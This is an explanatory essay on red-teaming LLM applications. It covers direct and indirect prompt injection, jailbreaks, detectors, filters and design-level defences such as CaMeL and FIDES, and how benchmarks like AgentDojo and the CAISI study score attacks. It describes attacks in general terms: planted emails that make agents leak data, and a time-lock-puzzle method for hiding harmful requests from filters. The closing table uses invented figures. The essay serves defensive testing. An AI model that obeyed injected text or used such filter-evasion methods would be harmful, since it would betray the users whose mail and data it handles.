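# Red-teaming and adversarial testing of LLM application defences

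## LLM applications, their defences and adversarial tests

An LLM application is a product that combines a large language model (LLM) with instructions, data sources and often tools. Developers protect these products by writing rules into the prompt, training the model to resist attacks, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting what it can do. Adversarial testing means attacking such a product to find where those protections fail before somebody hostile does.

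*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical email assistant. It reads the user's inbox and calendar and can send messages. If the user asks about a project's status, it searches recent mail and writes a summary. If the user wants regular collaborators to know about next week's holiday, it works out who they are from past meetings and emails them. It counts as an agent because it can take actions through tools.

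### One stream of text

To answer a request, the assistant's software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails the search found, in that order. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he told GPT-3 to translate some text, the text contained a command to write something else, and the model followed that command. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as code. Web developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models,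 but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned against relying on the analogy with SQL injection. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a fix can enforce the distinction between instructions and data in a database, but a language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

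Modern models use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and training teaches them to rank these sources. This is meant to make the assistant treat an email that arrives through a tool as information and never as instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect the way a model internally represents the role of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. On passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability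 of 85% that the text was reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the probe's result followed the text's style when style and tag conflicted.

The same measure also predicted whether attacks worked, which is stronger evidence than a single gardening conversation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. These results suggest that an agent can give some of the user's authority to an email that sounds like the user.

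Models still resist many attacks. In another of the paper's experiments, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks but still do not track where text came from. Their suspicion rests largely on other groups' findings, but if correct, it would explain why attacks with unfamiliar wording so often succeed.

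### Who attacks whom

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. This hardly matters for the email assistant because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the assistant has the same access as its user, who gains nothing by attacking it. It matters more for a car dealer's chatbot, because a customer might try to make it offer a large discount.

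In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the application will read, and the victim is usually the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user. They showed that web page text hidden from human visitors could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had it read the page. They also pointed out that a program that both reads and sends email could spread an injected message from inbox to inbox, like a computer worm. Many papers call the attack "agent hijacking" when the target can use tools.

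This is the attack to worry about for the email assistant. The outsider might want to extract confidential plans, send a colleague a message in the user's name asking for approval of something risky, or hide an email that the user needs to see. The outsider may need only the user's email address to get the text in front of the model.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce output its developer has forbidden. For example, a user might ask an email assistant for weapon-making instructions, claiming they are for a thriller. Here the user is the attacker, the developer's safety rules are the target, and other people suffer any harm.

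The term "prompt injection" is used inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Yet the security company Pillar Security notes that jailbreaking is classed as prompt injection in two standard threat catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" might address any of these attacks, so a buyer has to ask which ones it covers.

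### Where the defences sit

The families of defence occupy different places in the assistant, and several can operate at once.

Some defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around the emails, replaces the spaces inside them with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text formatted this way. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end of the prompt, after the emails.

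Some defences train the model itself on attacks, using examples of injected commands or jailbreaks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks outside the training set. StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection this way, and Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks.

A detector usually checks emails before they reach the model and flags suspicious ones. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. TaskTracker instead compares the main model's activations before and after the model reads an email to detect a change of task. Ordinary business email is full of requests, so a stricter detector also blocks more legitimate messages.

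Hidden-signal checks run alongside the main task and rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined two. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the incoming text and tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably overridden that instruction. MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task, and attributes any tool call that occurs in both runs to an injection.

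An output-safety filter blocks forbidden content in the model's output before it reaches the user. It is mainly a defence against jailbreaks. The filter might block instructions for making a weapon but let a confidential budget reach a stranger, because nothing in the budget is forbidden in itself. Red Hat, a software company, therefore recommends also checking for passwords and personal data at this stage.

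Some defences enforce limits outside the model, using ordinary code between the model and the mail server. The code can restrict recipients, require the user's confirmation, or fix the list of actions before the model opens any email. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, a fixed plan contains one calendar lookup and one message to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry could still corrupt the message, but it could not add a second recipient. David C emphasises this type of defence most, and relays a simple rule that a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Such designs can support guarantees, though theoretical work has to define their limits. User confirmation is weaker than it looks, because tired users approve things they shouldn't.

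### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases that anyone can rerun, so results from different systems are roughly comparable. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking, and each case pairs a user's legitimate task with a malicious task hidden in the data. A test is static if its attacks come from a fixed list written before anyone examined the defence.

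Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a particular system by people or programs acting for its defenders. It normally involves adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit how the defence works or responds. Red-teaming and benchmark testing overlap, since a red team can use a benchmark's tasks and write its own attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined them in this way to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), which had done well on the AgentDojo benchmark. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the strongest attack already in the benchmark hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. A joint team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some of the benchmark's workspace tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in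 81% of cases.

That model is old now, but the gap persisted. Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Static tests are still useful for catching known failures that return after a software update, but they are poor evidence of how well a defence will withstand an attacker who has seen it.

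Red-teaming most closely resembles conventional penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a network or website. Many of the same techniques apply, particularly when testing the assistant's code and permissions. But the NCSC observes that testing an LLM application may require something closer to social engineering, which relies on persuasion. The fixes also differ, because a programmer can remove the cause of an SQL injection flaw, whereas training the model against one injected email stops only that email and perhaps similar ones.

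Each of these tests needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may have access to the model's full internals, to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only to the finished text. A stranger writing to the email assistant often has less access than any of these, since the reply goes to the user. Nasr and colleagues also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. A company deciding whether to ship an assistant may also care how it fares against attackers who have only an afternoon, which requires a second threat model.

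Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. Which of these is counted can change the result considerably. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. Repeated attempts matter because the model's output varies from run to run and an attacker who sends emails can usually try again. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, so CAISI advises reading the results task by task.

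### Mapping the limits of a defence

A developer who measures only that, say, 20% of attacks succeed knows that the assistant has a problem but little about where it is. Mapping the limits of a defence means finding out which attacks get through each layer and how much effort they take.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences missed it, and the model called the send-email tool with the right recipient and content. The organisers recorded each stage separately. Of 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 made the model call the tool, and only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences.

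The stages depended on one another. Emails that the defences caught had triggered the tool far more often than emails that they missed. Presumably a blunt command is likely to make the model act but is easy to detect, while a message that resembles ordinary office email is harder to detect but often has no effect. The model's own resistance and the detector therefore compensated for each other's failures, which testing them separately would not have shown.

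One detector, a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections, also took five to six times as many attempts to get past as the text classifiers did. That difference may not matter to an outside attacker who can send unlimited email, but it probably does to one whose failed attempts set off an alarm or who must succeed with a single message.

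## What theory says about testing a defence

The figures so far all came from attacks. For some kinds of software, a developer can go further and prove before release that a particular failure cannot happen. Whether this is possible for an LLM application depends on the part, because some learned their behaviour from examples and others are ordinary code.

### Why learned defences have to be attacked

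A proof needs an exact specification of what the program may and may not do. For a parameterised database query, the specification is that the visitor's input never runs as a command. The email assistant's detector has no comparable specification. "Please send the budget to Dana" is routine from a colleague and usually suspicious from a stranger, but the stranger may be the new accountant. Developers train a classifier because nobody has written a rule that sorts every possible email correctly.

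The range of possible inputs is also unlimited. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in infinitely many ways. Reading a language model's code doesn't help much either, because the code is a fairly short set of arithmetic operations and the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read as rules. Ye and colleagues' probe predicted attack success from a model's internal activations, but they had to run attacks to learn that it worked.

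David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be. He expects defenders to reduce its likelihood and impact, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. His "may never" is suitably cautious, because the argument rests on how current models process text and doesn't prove that no future model could keep instructions and data apart.

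### What a failed attack proves

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If a red team sends the assistant 10,000 malicious emails and none works, other emails might still work. Statistics can turn the result into an upper limit on the defence's failure rate, but only for emails drawn in the same way, and a real attacker looks specifically for emails that get through.

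Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works, and they are stronger evidence when the attackers were skilled, had time, and knew the defence's design. Security researchers therefore normally assume that the attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues trace this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and outsiders can often reconstruct them by trial and error, so a defence that depends on secrecy may stop working without its owner noticing.

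Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep some things secret, such as the model's weights, but say the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the system. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Cryptographers define security over every possible attacker within some computational limit, including attackers nobody has thought of. That limit has to be far beyond practical reach. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome a defence in 24 hours, computational difficulty does not really make it secure.

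### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers learned these lessons on image classifiers before chatbots were common. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it wrongly. To make one, an attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process. A typical rule limits the change to each pixel to about 3% of the full brightness range.

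Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the classifier's errors in place. The study's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model.

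One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. The encoded brightness changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

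Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers said it was "computationally impossible" to build an attack that would work across many of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues built one by averaging the gradient over random choices, and accuracy dropped from 32.8% to zero.

The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Those claims were modest, with only 47% accuracy under attack for the better defence, and the designers had already tested against strong attacks. The precedent therefore shows that a high score against weak attacks is poor evidence that a defence works, but not that every learned defence fails.

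The study also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a multi-step one, with a caution that the list might not cover every case. Others began to use the list as a pass-or-fail test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that some cases of gradient obfuscation show none of these signs, so passing the checklist is not conclusive.

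Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences, which suggests that the pattern has repeated. However, simple automated attacks worked better against image defences than any human could, while automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely outperform them. A language-model defence that has survived only automated attacks has therefore passed an easier test than the image defences faced.

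### A formal limit on filtering

Theory can sometimes show that failures must exist, whereas tests find them one at a time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows this for filters.

Ball and colleagues consider a powerful model that the developer does not trust and a filter that accepts or rejects each prompt. Whoever trains the filter can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals. The filter must accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything, and there must be many different ordinary prompts. It must also run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues justify this last condition by arguing that a developer who could run an equally powerful, trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

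Under these conditions, they prove that for any such source of ordinary prompts, there is some model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no filter of this kind can distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a long computation. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a random number r. The key to the message comes from the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without p and q, someone has to start with r and square it t times in sequence, taking the remainder each time. As far as anyone knows, extra machines don't speed this up. The attacker knows p and q, so they can reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p−1)(q−1) and finish in far fewer steps.

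The attacker encrypts a harmful request with this key, which gives a string of bits that looks random, and then hides the string in innocent text. A language model normally chooses each token by making a random draw, and the attacker uses the encrypted bits in place of those draws. The resulting prompt reads like an ordinary one because it comes from practically the same distribution. The target model recovers the bits from the words, does the t squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for t squarings cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

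Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. The result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the text.

The proof uses a target model built to decode hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses have a history of becoming real ones. They cite a 2016 attack that stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw once regarded as an edge case. This is a fair warning, although the theorem doesn't show how often a real filter fails on a real model, or on which prompts. It rules out a filtering method guaranteed to work for every possible model, but not defences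 that read the model's internals.

The same reasoning limits testing. A red team that only sends prompts and reads answers has the same access as the person training the filter, and would almost never find one of the hidden requests by trying ordinary-looking prompts. But the theorem is only about recognising bad text. If the code around the email assistant never allows messages to strangers, a hidden request that reaches the assistant cannot make it send one.

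### CaMeL and guarantees by design

The best argument against relying on tests starts from defences that don't have to recognise attacks. For these defences, it doesn't matter how many ways an attack can be worded. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) takes this approach with CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

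Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise recent messages about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the top email in the inbox to an outsider. An ordinary agent reads the messages and then decides what to do next with the planted instruction in its context.

In CaMeL, a privileged model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that searches the inbox, gets a summary of the results, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary there. The program is complete before the assistant opens any email. An interpreter then runs it and keeps the search results in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.

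To get the summary, the program passes that variable to a quarantined model, which can read text and return a value but has no tools. Even if the planted instruction fully controls this model's output, the model cannot send anything.

The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and the summary inherits these tags from the emails. Before a tool runs, a security policy checks the tags on its inputs and can, for instance, block private material from being sent to someone with no right to read it. This check is needed when an attacker leaves the plan intact but corrupts the values that pass through it, for example when the recipient's address comes from an email.

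*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity, the property that holds by construction. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier steps return. An agent has control-flow integrity if every plan it can follow depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can still influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step. For example, when the user has asked the agent to alert the client if the project is late, an email that falsely reports a delay could trigger the alert.

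### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and one for whether it is secret. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label, so one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. A policy can then block any email from an untrusted conversation to an outside address, whatever the model writes.

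A simple version of this would soon leave the agent unable to act. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does, and lets a quarantined model answer questions about it in a restricted format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES.

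*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) offers the strongest guarantee of this kind. It defines a small programming language for agents and proves that every program in it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the agent's trusted behaviour, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This rules out even the false alert to the client. The proofs were checked with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and they cover the actual interpreter that calls the model.

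A proof like this covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker has read the design. Testing cannot establish this, however many attacks fail.

### The cost in usefulness

A plan written in advance suits some tasks better than others. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is not data-independent, because the agent has to read the list to learn which tools it needs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failed tasks came from committing to a plan too early.

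CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The test used teams of agents and no security policies. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that models that plan better lose less task success.

Small models lose far more of their ability to complete tasks under CaMeL. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 runs, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% when undefended. On one model, 68% of the generated programs would not run. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens.

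Policy checks can further reduce an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that enabling them halved CaMeL's usefulness. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. FIDES did only 6.3% worse than a basic agent when neither had policy checks, and with checks on it completed more tasks than the basic agent did. These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but they show that the loss can range from a small part of a product's usefulness to most of it.

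### What the guarantees leave to test

A guarantee is only as good as the policy that the code enforces. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules or plan for the code to enforce. Attacks succeeded in 676, 435 and 214 of the same 13,935 runs, respectively, because the models had written rules that permitted them. Progent's rules also blocked at least a quarter of the actions that agents attempted under attack, so they were both too loose and too strict. People who write policies can make the same mistakes, and proving that code enforces a policy won't reveal them.

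The code may not enforce the policy correctly either. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's implementation. In one, a program starts with a flag that means "the customer is rich" and clears it only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag.

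The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Whether the policy blocked a run reveals one bit of a secret, and enough reruns could reveal the whole secret. Both leaks show that the tracking has gaps, though neither is easy to exploit because an outsider cannot write CaMeL's programs.

CaMeL has no soundness proof comparable to Garby and colleagues', and its language makes one harder to produce. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse before they run. Testing is still useful when a defence has a proof. In Garby and colleagues' benchmark runs, 2 of 1,296 attacks on their verified agent succeeded, so a benchmark's definition of an attack may include behaviour that the theorem does not rule out.

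Guarantees can also fail when protected components are combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Although every agent followed its own rules, the coordinating agent pasted the database summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and planned the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by passing instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

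These guarantees largely don't cover attacks that corrupt only text. In the Project X example, the malicious email could make the quarantined model report that the project is on schedule when it is months late. The plan would run as written, and the manager would receive a false message. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, CapLite, has this limit. It prevents injected text from adding an action or redirecting one to a recipient the user didn't name, and no attack on it succeeded in 13,935 runs. But it doesn't restrict what a message says, and the attack count excluded a goal that only required a planted sentence in the final answer.

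Jailbreaks are outside too, because both CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's instructions as trusted.

### Whether testing is the only way

Detectors, output-safety filters and a model's trained resistance mostly have to be tested by attacking them. Theory can show that some filters must fail, but finding where a particular filter fails still requires an attack. The actions of a well-designed agent don't have to be tested this way. For example, whether a stranger's email can add a step to a CaMeL plan depends on ordinary code, so a proof is better evidence than any test.

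This is consistent with the NCSC's preference for limits enforced in ordinary code, and David C cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major works on that approach. A red team facing an agent built this way should spend less time rewording injected commands and more time testing the policies, the interpreter, the connections between agents, and whether what the user reads is true. A developer who cannot accept the loss of usefulness, and lets the model choose its actions as it reads, has only test results as evidence that the agent is secure.

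## How a test is designed and scored

Suppose the email assistant's developer lets the model choose its actions as it reads, and wants to know how easily an outsider could steal a confidential budget from a user's mailbox. The assistant has three layers of defence. A detector screens incoming email, the model has been trained to resist injected commands, and ordinary code blocks anything sent outside the company unless the user has written to that recipient before.

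### Turning a worry into a test case

The budget is the asset, the thing the attacker wants. The red team then defines a forbidden action, which here is the assistant sending the budget, or figures from it, to an address outside the company. "The assistant gets hijacked" would be too vague, because two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether it had happened.

The attacker in this threat model can send the user any number of emails but cannot see the user's screen or change the developer's instructions. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the team assumes the attacker knows how all three layers work. This assumption is realistic because anyone can subscribe to the assistant and practise on their own mailbox.

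Smaller facts known to the attacker can also affect the success rate. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a GPT-4o agent with a message that named neither the user nor the model, and it succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Adding both correct names raised the rate to 47.7%, but a wrong name for either one cut it to about 23%. That model is old, but testers should still specify in the threat model which facts the attacker has and which they would have to guess.

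The injection point is where the attacker's text enters, which in this test is the body of an email that the assistant opens while doing a task the user requested. Testers have to confirm in the logs that the assistant opened the email, because otherwise they would credit the defences with stopping an attack that the model never read.

A result for one injection point may not hold for another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Across 13 models, testing outputs alone understated the higher of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points for the median model. But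 in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, the model that was safer against attacks through outputs was less safe against attacks through descriptions, so a buyer who tested only one injection point could easily have picked the wrong model.

The team also has to choose the user's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence in which the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and attacks then succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. Many of their user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required sending something, so the agent had not picked the tool that the attack needed. In 17% of cases, the user's task required every tool that the attack did. The budget test should therefore include many tasks that involve sending email.

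Finally, the test needs a judge, which is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded. The team plants a made-up figure in the budget that appears nowhere else, and a program searches outgoing mail for it. The model might round the figure or write it out in words, so a person also reads every message the assistant sends outside the company.

The judge can apply a strict or a relaxed standard of success. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, records both. An attack is a strict success if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed success if the agent merely attempts the harmful action. For example, an attack that makes an assistant try to send a budget to a mistyped address meets only the relaxed standard. No theft occurs, but the attacker has still taken control of the model.

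### Measuring what the defences cost

An assistant that never opens email would pass this test, so the team also runs ordinary tasks without an attack. The team records how many of these tasks the assistant completes and how many harmless emails the detector blocks. Some of the harmless emails should resemble attacks, such as a real colleague's request for the budget. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would block about one legitimate message a day for a user who receives 100.

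A defence can look good on attack figures alone and still stop an application from completing many ordinary tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that cut attack success on GPT-4o from 58% to 8%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 41%.

An agent can also look secure because it hesitates. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experiments therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A test of a finished product should use the system prompt that customers will get and record how often hesitation stopped the attack.

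### How AgentDojo pairs tasks

AgentDojo turns these choices into a reusable test. Each case pairs a user task, such as counting today's appointments, with an injection task, such as emailing a security code to an outside address. The benchmark inserts the attack at placeholders in simulated mailboxes, calendars and bank records, where an outsider could plausibly write. Each user task also lists the tool calls needed to complete it, which helps the designers put the attack in something the agent will read.

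AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In the first version, the office workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gave 240 cases, and the four environments had 629 in total. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added cases are in the workspace. The same few attacker goals recur across these cases, so the 949 results are not independent evidence.

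Short programs then compare the environment before and after the run. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo reports three rates: user tasks completed without an attack, user tasks completed under attack, and attacker goals reached. These need not add up to 100%, since an agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same run. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot do the task even when its own user asks, a failed attack is not evidence that the agent is secure. In 2024, weaker models often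 tried to follow an injection but failed to carry it out.

Benchmarks can have bugs that distort their scores. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the attack text overwrote information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. One check required exactly one new message in someone's inbox, so any agent that sent two failed. After they fixed such faults, GPT-4o's task completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

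Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a worse fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Its software added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent weakness had come from the test. A team can catch this kind of error by checking a sample of successes and failures by hand before trusting the totals.

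### The CAISI study

Before CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo. They added injection tasks for risks it had not covered. In one, the agent had command-line access to an isolated computer, and the attacker wanted it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. Others involved stealing all the user's cloud files and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

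The red team developed its attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The 81% success rate, up from 11%, came from these held-out tasks. Testers who revise an attack 50 times against one task may exploit a quirk of that task, and testing on held-out tasks shows whether the attack works more widely.

The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which the red team had not used to develop them. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they attack. But all four environments share AgentDojo's software and style, so a real mailbox would be a harder test of that conclusion.

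Across CAISI's five malicious tasks, from the harmless email to the ransom, the average success rate on one attempt was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script succeeded often and was highly damaging, because it can open the way to many other attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences still make it worth defending against.

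An average can hide these differences between tasks. If an update cut the success rate of the harmless email from 90% to 10%, the five-task average would fall by 16 percentage points, but the ransom attack would be just as dangerous. Debenedetti and colleagues found an even wider spread in 2024. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time across the Slack tasks, but never when the goal was to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one of the two, which the strict check counted as a failure.

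The budget team therefore reports the success rate for each attacker goal separately and states how a success would harm the user. It could multiply each rate by an estimate of the damage, but the estimates would be rough, and readers should be able to see the unweighted rates.

### Running the test and mapping the layers

The red team testing the email assistant has 40 user tasks. It develops attacks on 20 and holds out the other 20. It decides in advance that testers may spend up to 16 hours on each type of attack, after which they must choose the version that did best on the development tasks and stop changing it. They run that version ten times on each held-out task. If they tried many versions on the held-out tasks and reported the best, luck would inflate the result.

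The team repeats the runs with each layer switched off in turn. Nobody can switch off a model's training, so for that layer the team replaces the model with a script that obeys any instruction it finds in an email. The table gives the results, all of which are invented numbers.

| Invented results: thefts in 200 held-out runs | Blunt command from a stranger | Routine-looking request from a stranger | Routine-looking request from someone the user has answered before |
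|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Detector off | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Recipient rule off | 1 | 39 | 43 |
| Model replaced by an obedient script | 0 | 0 | 158 |
| Effort to develop the attack | 1 hour | 6 hours | 14 hours, plus one reply from the user |

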